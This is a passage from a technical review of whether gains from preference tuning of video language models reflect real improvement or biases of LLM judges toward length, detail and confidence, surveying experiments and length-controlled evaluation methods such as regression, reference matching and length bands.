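| SSV2 | 48.91% | 54.34% | 5.43 | 54.66% | 0.32 |
| Average | 70.20% | 75.64% | 5.45 | 77.02% | 1.37 |

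Plain self-rewarding accounts for about 80% of the total improvement. The revised description, which is the paper's contribution, adds the rest. Simpler descriptions add less. The average is 76.19% with a description written once and never revised, and 75.80% with a new one each round, which is barely above the average with no description.

One explanation is that the judge rewards length. The self-rewarding model's pass rate rose as its answers grew, even though the researchers report that the additions became less relevant and less grounded. The mean scores offer some support for this explanation. On TGIF, the model's pass rate rose by 3.5 points while its mean score slipped from 3.10 to 3.09, so it must have done worse at other grades. The same calculation gives smaller losses on MSVD, MSRVTT and SSV2. With the description, the loss appears only on TGIF. As with LLaVA-Hound-DPO, padding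 could produce this pattern, but so could other changes, and the losses are small.

The other explanation is that the longer answers also contain more true information, as the fifth-round lip-gloss answer does. A comparison of the two arms favours this explanation, or at least shows that the judge doesn't reward length alone, since the arm with the shorter answers has the higher pass rate on all seven test sets. But the comparison doesn't show what produced the 5.45 points that self-rewarding gained on its own, because ISR-DPO's answers probably grew as well.

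Self-rewarding raised scores by an average of 6.5 points on ActivityNet, VIDAL and WebVid, the collections that supplied the training videos, and by 4.7 points on the other four. A judge's bias toward long answers should raise scores on all seven, so the extra 1.8 points seem more likely to come from training on similar videos.

Two gaps in the design prevent us from separating these explanations. No arm held length fixed, for example by pairing only answers of equal length. The first-round model had also already been through DPO, so the length curves begin after what may be the most important step. Zhang and colleagues' SFT model averaged 60.6% on these seven sets. The first stage of DPO therefore added about 9.6 points, more than the 6.8 that ISR-DPO added over the next eight rounds. There is no record of that first stage's effect on length.

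The self-rewarding model's pass rate at every round would also help, but the paper reports only its final results. ISR-DPO had made about four fifths of its improvement by the fifth round. If the self-rewarding model's pass rate also levelled off around then while its answers kept growing, length would be a poor explanation for the later scores.

### Verdicts from GPT-4 and from people

Ahn and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare answers from the two ninth-round models and choose the better one or declare a tie. On every test set, ISR-DPO won between 52% and 58% of comparisons, while the self-rewarding model won at most 32%. Ahn and colleagues conclude that ISR-DPO conveys more relevant and accurate information in fewer words.

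The result shows that a language-model judge doesn't have to favour the longer answer. However, GPT-4's prompt discouraged extra length by saying that a response should not contain sentences unrelated to the question, such as a description of the background when the question is about a man. GPT-4 compared the answers with a reference and didn't see the video. ISR-DPO could therefore have won by being more accurate, by staying on the subject, or both. A fairer test of accuracy would have GPT-4 mark only the false statements in each answer.

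The human study has a similar limitation. For each of 100 questions, Ahn and colleagues showed 15 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the reference and frames from the video, and asked them to choose between two answers. When the models judged the same pairs, the self-rewarding judge agreed with the workers 59% of the time and the judge with the description agreed 75% of the time. Ahn and colleagues had told the workers to avoid answers with unfounded details and to penalise ones that strayed from the question. Some of the 16-point difference may therefore arise because the workers and the judge with the description both penalised rambling answers.

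Random guessing on 100 questions would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the self-rewarding judge's 59% was hard to distinguish from chance by the workers' standards. Yet training on choices like these raised the average pass rate by more than five points. A weak preference for accuracy could explain the gain, since small advantages add up over 17,000 pairs. The judge could also have consistently preferred something that the workers, but not the test judge, had been told to penalise, such as extra detail.

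A later retest suggests that the judged gain overstates the improvement in video understanding. *VideoSAVi* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2024) tested both LLaVA-Hound-DPO and the ISR-DPO model on six other benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. On five of them, the ISR-DPO model's score differed from LLaVA-Hound-DPO's by −0.3 to +1.9 points, an average gain of 1.0. On the sixth, EgoSchema, which uses three-minute first-person videos, it scored 46.2% compared with 36.1%. Different benchmarks measure different skills, so the 1-point average gain doesn't disprove the 7-point gain on the judged sets. Wordier answers can't easily explain the large gain on EgoSchema, which suggests that the extra rounds taught the model something real. *VideoSAVi* didn't include the self-rewarding arm, so it isn't clear whether this gain depended on the description.

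Other researchers could settle some of these questions with little work. The code repository for *i-SRT* includes the ninth-round model and the evaluation scripts, so they could measure its answers and compare them with LLaVA-Hound-DPO's. Recreating the self-rewarding arm would take more work, because the repository lists the code for building preference pairs and for training as "coming soon".

### Lengths before and after tuning in other studies

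Few papers report answer lengths before and after tuning for video models, and the closest figures come from work on images. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) applied DPO to models that both interpret and generate images. DPO aimed at interpretation lengthened the average answer only from 32.7 to 34.9 words. Even so, average length and average score had a correlation of 0.97 across the tuning methods in the study. The score measured how much of the expected content an answer contained, which favored longer answers, and the paper attributes part of the gain to length. The same DPO model had the best accuracy (0.834) on a separate test with short answers, where extra words couldn't help. Both explanations therefore seem partly right in this study.

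Answers can also get longer while conveying less. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) examined image models after preference tuning intended to reduce hallucination. One of them, RLAIF-V, wrote slightly longer captions than the untuned model (93.4 words against 89.7) but named fewer kinds of object (2.2 per caption against 3.2). Word counts alone would miss this loss of detail, so studies of video tuning need to report how many claims an answer makes as well as its length.

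Some developers try to prevent answers from growing longer during tuning. For text models, *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that repeated DPO can make answers both better and wordier, and added a length penalty, which applies to true and false sentences alike.

*video-SALMONN 2* (2025) instead changes how the pairs are chosen. It also runs several rounds of DPO on video captions, but a separate language model judges them. That model compares each caption with a list of events from a reference caption and counts the events that are missing, wrongly described or invented. The caption with fewer errors becomes the preferred one. Making a caption longer therefore lowers its error count when the extra text adds a listed event and raises it when the event isn't on the list. Empty remarks about how dynamic or practical something is would not change the count.

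## Experiments on whether judges reward length, detail and confidence

The results for LLaVA-Hound-DPO and ISR-DPO don't show how their judges would have graded the same facts in a longer, more detailed or more confident answer. Some experiments test this directly by taking answers of known quality, varying their style or sorting them by style, and counting how often the judge goes wrong. Most use text or still images, so they are better evidence of judges' general tendencies than of how any particular video judge has behaved.

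### Judges often choose the more detailed answer when it is wrong

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language judges an image, a question and two answers, and asked which answer was better. Human annotators had already compared the same answers, and the researchers corrected the labels they found to be mistaken. One example was a question about the name of a park. The name isn't visible in the image, and the better answer doesn't supply one. The other answer gives a name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the name couldn't be determined.

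Zou and colleagues call an answer informative if it goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. For each pair, GPT-4o picked the more informative answer without seeing the image, under instructions to ignore correctness. People who did the same task on 100 pairs from each of two benchmarks agreed with GPT-4o 91% and 94% of the time. The researchers then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer or the less informative one. Informativeness bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two groups:

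$$\text{IB}=\text{Acc}_{\text{more informative answer preferred}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{less informative answer preferred}}$$

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the judge makes the same choice as people. Length bias has the same form:

$$\text{LB}=\text{Acc}_{\text{longer answer preferred}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{shorter answer preferred}}$$

A judge that doesn't give detail undue weight should do about equally well in both groups, so its informativeness bias should be close to zero. On the larger benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, every judge's bias was far from zero.

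| Judge | Accuracy, more informative answer preferred | Accuracy, less informative answer preferred | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 19.3 |

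When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o disagreed with them almost three times out of four. Hard questions can't explain this, because a judge that was guessing would agree with people half the time. The instructions may be part of the cause, since judging prompts of this kind commonly list depth and level of detail as criteria alongside accuracy. The human annotators worked from the same criteria but evidently gave accuracy more weight. The split also uses people's preferences as a stand-in for truth, and some annotators may have preferred a plainer answer just because it was to the point.

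The usual benchmark score hides a judge's bias towards detail. People preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the pairs, so a judge with this bias can still score above 65% overall. When Zou and colleagues balanced these pairs with the rest, accuracy fell to around 55%, slightly above chance. A video model that learned to add plausible but false details would produce more of the pairs these judges get wrong.

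The judges also made little use of the image. Without it, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%. No judge lost as much as 3 points on this benchmark or 5 points on VL-RewardBench, which includes questions designed to expose hallucination. The image helped more when the extra detail was misleading, and removing the image increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. This is a concern for video evaluation, where many judges read only text.

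Text-only video judges are given a caption or reference answer to make up for not seeing the video, and Zou and colleagues tested versions of both. When GPT-4o captioned the image before judging, its accuracy barely changed (65.8%). In the park example, the caption didn't mention whether a name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented name. The LLaVA-Hound judge, which also reads captions, has the same weakness whenever the caption doesn't cover a claim.

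Giving GPT-4o a reference answer helped more. When it first answered the question itself and then compared both candidate answers with its own, its informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 48.9 and its length bias from 32.9 to 16.9. But its overall accuracy fell to 65.1%, because it rejected some true details that its reference had left out. The researchers got the best results by having the judge correct both candidate answers against the image and merge them into one reference that covered every disputed detail. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8% overall and to 45.3% on the pairs where detail misled it. A stored reference in a video test may be more reliable than one the judge writes, but it can't cover every detail that a model might add.

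### Detail sways judges even at equal length

More informative answers tend to be longer, so a preference for one can look like a preference for the other. The difference is clearest in the Gemini judge, which has a length bias of 9.9 and an informativeness bias of 40.6.

To separate length from informativeness, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair with repetition or wordier phrasing, without adding information. They kept only pairs whose answers were then within five words of each other in length. With GPT-4o as the judge, informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6. Across four judges and both benchmarks, 61% to 83% of the bias remained.

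That may be an overestimate. The shorter answer was usually the less informative one, and it now contained padding. A judge that penalizes padding would score it lower, which would look like a preference for the more informative answer.

Still, equal length clearly doesn't mean equal detail. Here are two 19-word answers about the onion clip:

- "She puts the onion in the pan, and that is what she does after she has finished chopping it."
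- "She puts the onion in a pan with garlic, butter and salt while a friend sets the kitchen table."

The answer with the garlic and the friend contains several false claims, yet a judge with informativeness bias would probably score it higher. A regression that removes the effect of length would adjust both answers' scores equally. If preference tuning trained a video model to replace filler with invented detail, the word count of its answers might not change.

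### Tests of length alone disagree

Some judges can be misled by lengthening the worse of two answers. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and had another model roughly double the length of the worse one. The error rate of a small Llama judge rose from 24.9% to 58.5%, and that of a small Mistral judge from 34.7% to 65.7%. When the researchers cut the lengthened answers back to about their original length, the error rates fell to 24.6% and 29.9%. Cutting removed the added content along with the added words, so this experiment doesn't show which had misled the judges.

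Some other judges reward added substance but penalise filler. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared complete answers with truncated ones, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. When the longer answer added only filler, three judges tended to favour it, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked it down. A judge can be accurate overall and still favour length. In a different paper with the same title, *Judging the Judges* (2025), the most accurate judge of answers about charts, LLaVA-Critic-7B, also had the highest length bias.

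Results can conflict even for the same judge. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual study, GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers was 11.3 points stronger than people's, while Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.9 points weaker. When people rated two answers as tied and a judge didn't, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. But Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges, including GPT-4o-mini. On a set of chat answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict never exceeded 0.011.

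The studies differ in their measures as well as their data. PRIMEAPE compares the judge with people, whereas Norman and colleagues look only at the judge's verdicts, under a single set of instructions. They also don't separate pairs in which the longer answer was better from pairs in which it was worse, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Their result is good evidence against a blanket preference for long answers, but it doesn't rule out a bias that depends on which answer is right, like the one Zou and colleagues found.

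Telling a judge to ignore length doesn't make it neutral either, and the remaining bias can be against longer answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, included this instruction in every prompt. They used 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions, in which both answers were meant to be correct and complete but one was clearer. They padded either the clearer answer or the other one, and counted a bias only if the share of verdicts that changed was more than 5 percentage points higher than when they sent the same prompt again. All five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, showed a bias when the clearer answer was padded, which means they penalised the padding. With judges like these, a tuned model that only became wordier would be more likely to lose points than to gain them.

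*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that judges are lenient toward long answers. GPT-4o-mini checked trivia answers from two small models against stored reference answers, and the answers it marked wrong tended to be longer. A randomly chosen answer marked wrong was longer than a randomly chosen answer marked right about 67% of the time for the Llama model and 69% for the Mistral model. On 200 answers, the judge's labels agreed with human labels much better than a word-overlap measure did.

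A reference answer probably helped the judge there, but the pattern may reflect the models' behavior more than the judge's. A model that doesn't know the answer may ramble, which would make its wrong answers longer whether or not the judge favors length. The comparison is also between answers from the same model. Preference tuning can make right and wrong answers longer together, and a judge could reward that added length even if a model's wrong answers were always longer than its right ones.

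### Hedging costs more than confidence earns

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers to factual questions and added either a hedge, such as "I'm not sure", or a marker of confidence, such as "I am confident that", without changing the facts. Five judges then compared each answer with a reference. The table shows how often they accepted 844 GPT-4 answers that people had marked correct.

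| Judge | Unchanged | With a hedge | With a marker of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 91.2% |

Hedges lowered the acceptance rate for four of the five judges, by 19 points for GPT-4o. Markers of confidence didn't raise it for any of them. Human annotators were almost unaffected. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both unchanged and confident answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

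Hedges also made most of the judges more likely to reject wrong answers. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 85.3% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were unchanged and 89.8% when they contained a hedge. This judge could therefore accept more answers, both true and false, from a model that stopped hedging.

In the invented onion example, the more confident answer dropped "I think" and added "definitely". Going by these results, a judge would respond mainly to the removal of "I think".

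More recent judges show a similar asymmetry on much longer texts. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in a more confident and a less confident style while keeping the scientific content. Six language models then reviewed each version separately. Each model gave the higher score to the more confident version 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as to the less confident one. The average scores differed by 0.1 to 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. Compared with the original papers, the less confident versions scored significantly lower with all six reviewers, but the more confident versions scored significantly higher with only two.

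The same study is evidence against fluency as an explanation. The researchers also rewrote each paper with features typical of native or non-native academic English, and no reviewer's scores differed significantly between the versions. Both versions were grammatical and polished enough to publish, though, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge would treat the clumsy or broken sentences a weak video model might write.

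Penalising a hedge may not always be a bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) originally listed adding a hedge among the edits that should not change a judge's verdict, then removed it because a hedge changes how strongly the text commits to a claim. If the video plainly shows a woman frying an onion, "she might be frying it" is arguably a worse answer than "she is frying it". But preferring confident wording becomes a problem when the model has made up the claim.

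All of these experiments on confidence and fluency use text. No published experiment appears to add or remove hedges, or polish the wording, in answers about video.

### A video judge can become more lenient because of its prompt

A judge's prompt often contains a few worked examples, each with a question, a reference, an answer and a verdict. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the balance of accept and reject verdicts in these examples affects a judge's own verdicts on video answers. A fixed video model answered questions from NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and a text-only judge, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted or rejected each answer. The researchers gave the judge four examples at a time and varied how many were acceptances. On 200 questions from each set, the video model's answers were identical under every prompt, so any change in the verdicts came from the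 judge.

Two annotators labelled the same answers against the references without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed on 85% of the NExT-QA answers and 86% of the MSVD-QA answers, and another language model settled the rest.

| Acceptances among the four examples | NExT-QA answers accepted | MSVD-QA answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (first set of examples) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
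| Two (second set of examples) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human labels | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When the prompt included three example acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. Almost all the additional errors were false acceptances. Three example rejections did not have the opposite effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans slightly towards acceptance, so examples of acceptance affect it more than examples of rejection.

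The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because only one set of examples had three acceptances, and that set also had a different mix of question types. In a separate test with a single example in the prompt, accepted examples again led to higher pass rates than rejected ones, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 on MSVD-QA.

Even when the judge's overall pass rate matched people's, its individual verdicts were often wrong. With one of the balanced prompts, it wrongly accepted 40 of the 200 NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected 42, so the errors almost cancelled out in the pass rate. A stronger judge can do much better. In an audit of 300 verdicts in *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos*, a larger judge agreed with individual annotators 95.8% of the time, although those annotators could see its verdicts.

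A lenient judge doesn't automatically favour a tuned model. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts correct answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$. The model's pass rate is then

$$P=aq+b(1-q)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for the SFT model and the tuned model, the difference between their pass rates is

$$P_{\text{tuned}}-P_{\text{SFT}}=(a-b)(q_{\text{tuned}}-q_{\text{SFT}})$$

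This kind of judge can shrink a real gain but can't create one, because $a-b$, the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, can't exceed 1. In the NExT-QA results, the judge accepted 94% of correct answers and 76% of wrong ones when the prompt contained three acceptances. If tuning raised the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points, the pass rate would rise by only about 1.8 points. With three rejections in the prompt, it would rise by about 3.6 points.

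A lenient judge favours the tuned model when it accepts a larger share of that model's wrong answers than of the SFT model's. Suppose 56.5% of answers are correct both before and after tuning, but more detailed wording raises the share of wrong answers the judge accepts from 38% to 58%. The pass rate would rise by 8.7 points with no improvement in accuracy, slightly more than LLaVA-Hound-DPO's average gain of 8.1 points on the one-word sets. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test for this effect, but it is conceivable with the judge in this study, which is instructed to accept an answer even if it matches the reference only through "indirect context", and a detailed answer contains more that could match.

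A judge's leniency could also favour one model if the two were given different prompts. With a single example in the prompt, the NExT-QA pass rate ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% depending on which example the researchers sampled. Part of that range may come from the video model, which was also given the examples.

### When a judge's bias can explain a tuning gain

A judge's bias can explain a gain only if the bias exists in that evaluation, with that judge, prompt and type of reference, and preference tuning increased the trait that the judge rewards. For example, answer length can explain a gain only if tuning made the answers longer and the judge gives longer answers higher scores.

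GPT-3.5-turbo's acceptance rate for correct answers was 5.2 points lower when they contained a hedge. If a fifth of an SFT model's correct answers contained hedges and tuning removed them all, the acceptance rate for correct answers would rise by only about 1 point. Dropping hedges would therefore explain little of an 8-point gain under that judge, although it could explain more under GPT-4o.

Neither of the main video results comes with evidence both that the answers' style changed and that the judge rewards such a change. For LLaVA-Hound-DPO, Zhang and colleagues report neither how the answers' style changed nor how their judge responds to style. For the self-rewarding version of ISR-DPO, the answers clearly grew longer, but nobody has measured whether the judge used to calculate its pass rates rewards length. The experiments on other judges make a stylistic explanation plausible but don't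 show how much of either gain it accounts for. They also don't rule out that a judge hid part of a real improvement by penalising wordiness.

Both conditions are more likely to hold when the same judge labels the training pairs and grades the test, as in LLaVA-Hound's long-answer test. They wouldn't both hold if the test judge didn't share the labelling judge's preferences. But a different model may still share them, since all five judges in the table from Zou and colleagues favoured the more informative answer.

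## Comparing models at equal answer length

Answer length is the easiest confound to measure and therefore to adjust for. Researchers who evaluate text chatbots have several ways to estimate how two models would compare if their answers were equally long. Most of these methods need only the answers and the judge's verdicts, so anyone who has kept a video model's answers from before and after tuning could use them.

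### Removing the effect of length by regression

AlpacaEval tests text models on 805 instructions. For each instruction, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested model's response with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Length can easily change it. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report that the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9% when the model was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

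To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$P(m\text{ wins on }x)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length difference}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

$m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline, $x$ the instruction and $\sigma$ the same logistic function as in DPO. The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. Because $\tanh$ levels off, each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model vary with length. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the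 instruction, and the $\psi$ values let difficulty affect the two models differently.

Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

Suppose a model matches the baseline except that its responses are always one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 0.8. Since $\tanh(1)\approx0.76$, its predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.61)$, or about 65%. With the length term set to zero, the predicted win rate is 50%.

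The correction reduced the effect of the concise and detailed prompts, and the baseline model's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Dubois and colleagues also compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between responses from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The comparison also validates the method only against people's preferences. Voters may themselves favour longer responses, and they don't necessarily check whether a response is true.

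Length control can change which preference-tuning method scores best. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) trained the same Llama model with DPO and several of its variants, including CPO and KTO. CPO had a higher raw win rate than KTO (34.9% against 33.2%), but its responses were 15% longer. After length control, KTO led by 35.6% to 31.9%. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that one of its DPO-tuned models scored poorly on this test because the length correction penalised its longer responses.

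The regression can also inflate the score of a model that gives very short, bad answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and gave a length-controlled rate of 25.9%. Adding a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%. A video model could produce the same pattern without deliberate manipulation, for example by answering "It's unclear" whenever it can't follow the clip.

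### Matching the length of the reference

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdapAlpaca, which needs no length correction because the judge compares responses of similar length. GPT-4 writes five reference responses to each instruction, in ranges from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words. The judge then sees the reference from the same range as the tested response. A 150-word response is therefore compared with a reference of at most 200 words, whereas references in ordinary AlpacaEval average 363 words.

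The method rests on a division of response quality into two parts:

$$Q(z\mid x)\propto D(z\mid x)+H(z\mid x)$$

$D$ is the desirability of response $z$ to instruction $x$. It covers properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. $H$ is the response's "information mass", which tends to grow with length. Hu and colleagues measure $H$ by conditional entropy, an estimate of how much information the response contains given the instruction.

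The researchers tested each part separately. Pasting GPT-4's response three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Biased or illogical responses also lost, even though they contained about as much information as the originals. Asking for more detail raised both the amount of information and the win rate. The researchers conclude that judges prefer longer responses mainly because those responses contain more information.

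However, this division doesn't separate truth from style. Entropy doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, so the invented garlic in the onion clip can add to information mass just as the real cat does. The garlic lowers desirability only if the judge notices that it is false.

Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to examine DPO in the TÜLU 2 family of text models.

| Model size (parameters) | Average words before and after DPO | Gain in win rate, usual reference | Gain in win rate, matched reference | Share of gain remaining |
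|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204 → 283 | 4.73 | 3.20 | 68% |
| 13 billion | 193 → 277 | 6.47 | 5.10 | 79% |
| 70 billion | 184 → 267 | 8.33 | 6.96 | 84% |

Most of the gain remained after matching responses by length, so length alone doesn't explain why the judge preferred the tuned models. But the length ranges are so wide that a 210-word response and a 390-word response are compared with the same reference, so the matched gains may still include some effect of length.

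Hu and colleagues also argue that AdapAlpaca agrees with people better than the length-controlled win rate does. When GPT-4 was told to be concise, people preferred its responses to the usual references only 10.8% of the time, while the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. AdapAlpaca's win rates were within about 1 percentage point of people's. This comparison is not quite fair, because people saw responses of unequal length, while the length-controlled rate estimates the result at equal length. The two figures should therefore differ if people also like detail.

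A length-matched reference for a video would need to be accurate at every length. GPT-4 can draw on its training data to write a longer response to a general instruction, but a longer reference about a clip needs more facts from the clip. A model working from a caption of ten frames might invent those facts.

### Controlling length while the model writes

Another option is to cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that each model may write. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) did this for a method that reduces hallucination in image captions by adjusting parts of the model. Without a cap, the method also shortened captions from 61.1 to 29.6 words, so the researchers compared models under caps of 64, 80 and 128 tokens. They concluded that the reduction in hallucination was not just a result of shorter captions. The adjusted model still wrote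 less under each cap, though, because a cap shortens only the answers that would exceed it. A cap might also cut off a tuned video model's long answers mid-sentence while leaving the SFT model's answers intact.

Evaluators can instead request a length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) added a length limit to 802 of the AlpacaEval instructions. Each limit was the length of the shortest response from three strong models, so the reference response always met it. An evaluator could ask both video models to answer in at most 20 words. The answers would be complete sentences, but the test would also measure how well each model follows the limit. It would show how the models answer within 20 words, but the gain in the original, unrestricted test could still have come from length.

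*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* controls length without changing the prompt. At each step, a model scores every possible next token, including one that ends the caption. Raising that token's score makes the model stop earlier. The study applied this method to an untuned image model and compared it with four preference-tuned versions that hallucinated less.

Stopping the untuned model early, so that its captions were as long as a tuned model's, reproduced at most 24% of the tuned model's reduction in hallucination. The rest did not necessarily come from better grounding, because the tuned models also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images. When the untuned model stopped early enough to mention the same share of those objects, it reproduced 58% to 86% of the reduction for three of the four tuned models. At that point, the tuned captions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the untuned ones.

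So a comparison at equal length can overstate a tuned model's grounding, because captions of the same length can name different numbers of things. Making the tuned models write more didn't restore the missing objects either. Between 94% and 96% of the object mentions they added were of kinds they had already named.

### Comparing answers within length bands

A simpler method is to sort answers into bands by length and compare the two models within each band. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) used bands of 20 tokens to study text models before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers calculated the gain in reward within each band, then averaged these gains, giving more weight to bands with more answers. In every setting they tested, this average was substantially smaller than the overall gain, which means that much of the overall gain came from the models writing longer answers.

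Here is an invented example for a video model, with only two bands:

| Model | Short answers: share | Short answers: pass rate | Long answers: share | Long answers: pass rate | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| Tuned | 20% | 62% | 80% | 82% | 78% |

The SFT model's overall pass rate is $0.8\times60+0.2\times80=64$, and the tuned model's is $0.2\times62+0.8\times82=78$. The raw gain is 14 points, but the tuned model is only 2 points better in either band. The other 12 points come from the mix of lengths. Tuning moved 60% of the answers from the short band to the long one, where the SFT model's pass rate was already 20 points higher:

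$$\underbrace{0.6\times(80-60)}_{\text{more long answers}}+\underbrace{0.2\times2+0.8\times2}_{\text{higher pass rate in each band}}=12+2=14$$

The gain at equal length is 2 points in both bands, so the average is 2 however the bands are weighted. In real data, the gain usually differs between bands, and the average then depends on the weights. If the gain were 0 in the short band and 4 in the long one, it would average 0.8 points with the SFT model's mix of lengths and 3.2 with the tuned model's. A paper should therefore report the gain in each band as well as the average.

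Bands also need to be narrow. In the example, the SFT model's long answers might average 40 words and the tuned model's 90, in which case even the remaining 2 points could come from length. Narrower bands reduce this problem but contain fewer answers each, which makes the pass rates less certain.

### A regression for graded video answers

Banding ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. If an evaluator has both models' answers and a grade for each, a regression can use this information:

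$$g_{im}=\alpha_i+\tau T_m+\lambda\log_2 L_{im}+\varepsilon_{im}$$

The grade $g_{im}$ is for model $m$'s answer to question $i$. $T_m$ is 1 for the tuned model and 0 for the SFT model, $L_{im}$ is the number of words in the answer, and $\varepsilon_{im}$ is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The coefficients have the following meanings:

- $\alpha_i$ is how high answers to question $i$ tend to score, so an easy question has a high value.
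- $\tau$ is the expected difference in grade between a tuned answer and an SFT answer of the same length to the same question.
- $\lambda$ is the expected difference in grade between an answer and one twice as long, for the same model and question.

With one answer from each model, subtracting one equation from the other removes the question term:

$$g_{i,\text{tuned}}-g_{i,\text{SFT}}=\tau+\lambda\log_2\frac{L_{i,\text{tuned}}}{L_{i,\text{SFT}}}+\text{noise}$$

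If tuning typically doubles answer length, the logarithm averages 1. If the average grade also rises by 0.40 and $\lambda$ is 0.30, then $\tau$ is 0.10, and a quarter of the gain remains at equal length. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the same terms can go inside a logistic function, as in length-controlled AlpacaEval.

The method estimates $\lambda$ in the second equation by comparing questions where the answer grew a lot with questions where it grew only a little. If tuning exactly doubled every answer, an evaluator could not separate $\tau$ from $\lambda$. If it lengthened every answer by different amounts, $\tau$ would be an extrapolation to answers of equal length, which the data would not include. An evaluator should therefore report how many questions have answers of similar length from both models. The margin of error should also account for tests that ask several questions about one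 video, as LLaVA-Hound's long-answer test does, because a model that misreads the video may get all of them wrong.

Even with plenty of data, $\lambda$ may not be the effect of adding words, because answer lengths were determined by the models rather than assigned. An SFT model might write at length only when it recognises most of what happens in a clip, while the tuned model always writes at length. The SFT model's long answers would then come from the clips it recognised best, and comparing them with the tuned model's long answers would understate the benefit of tuning. The question term helps when a clip is easy for both models, but not when it is easy for only one.

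### What the lost 12 points could contain

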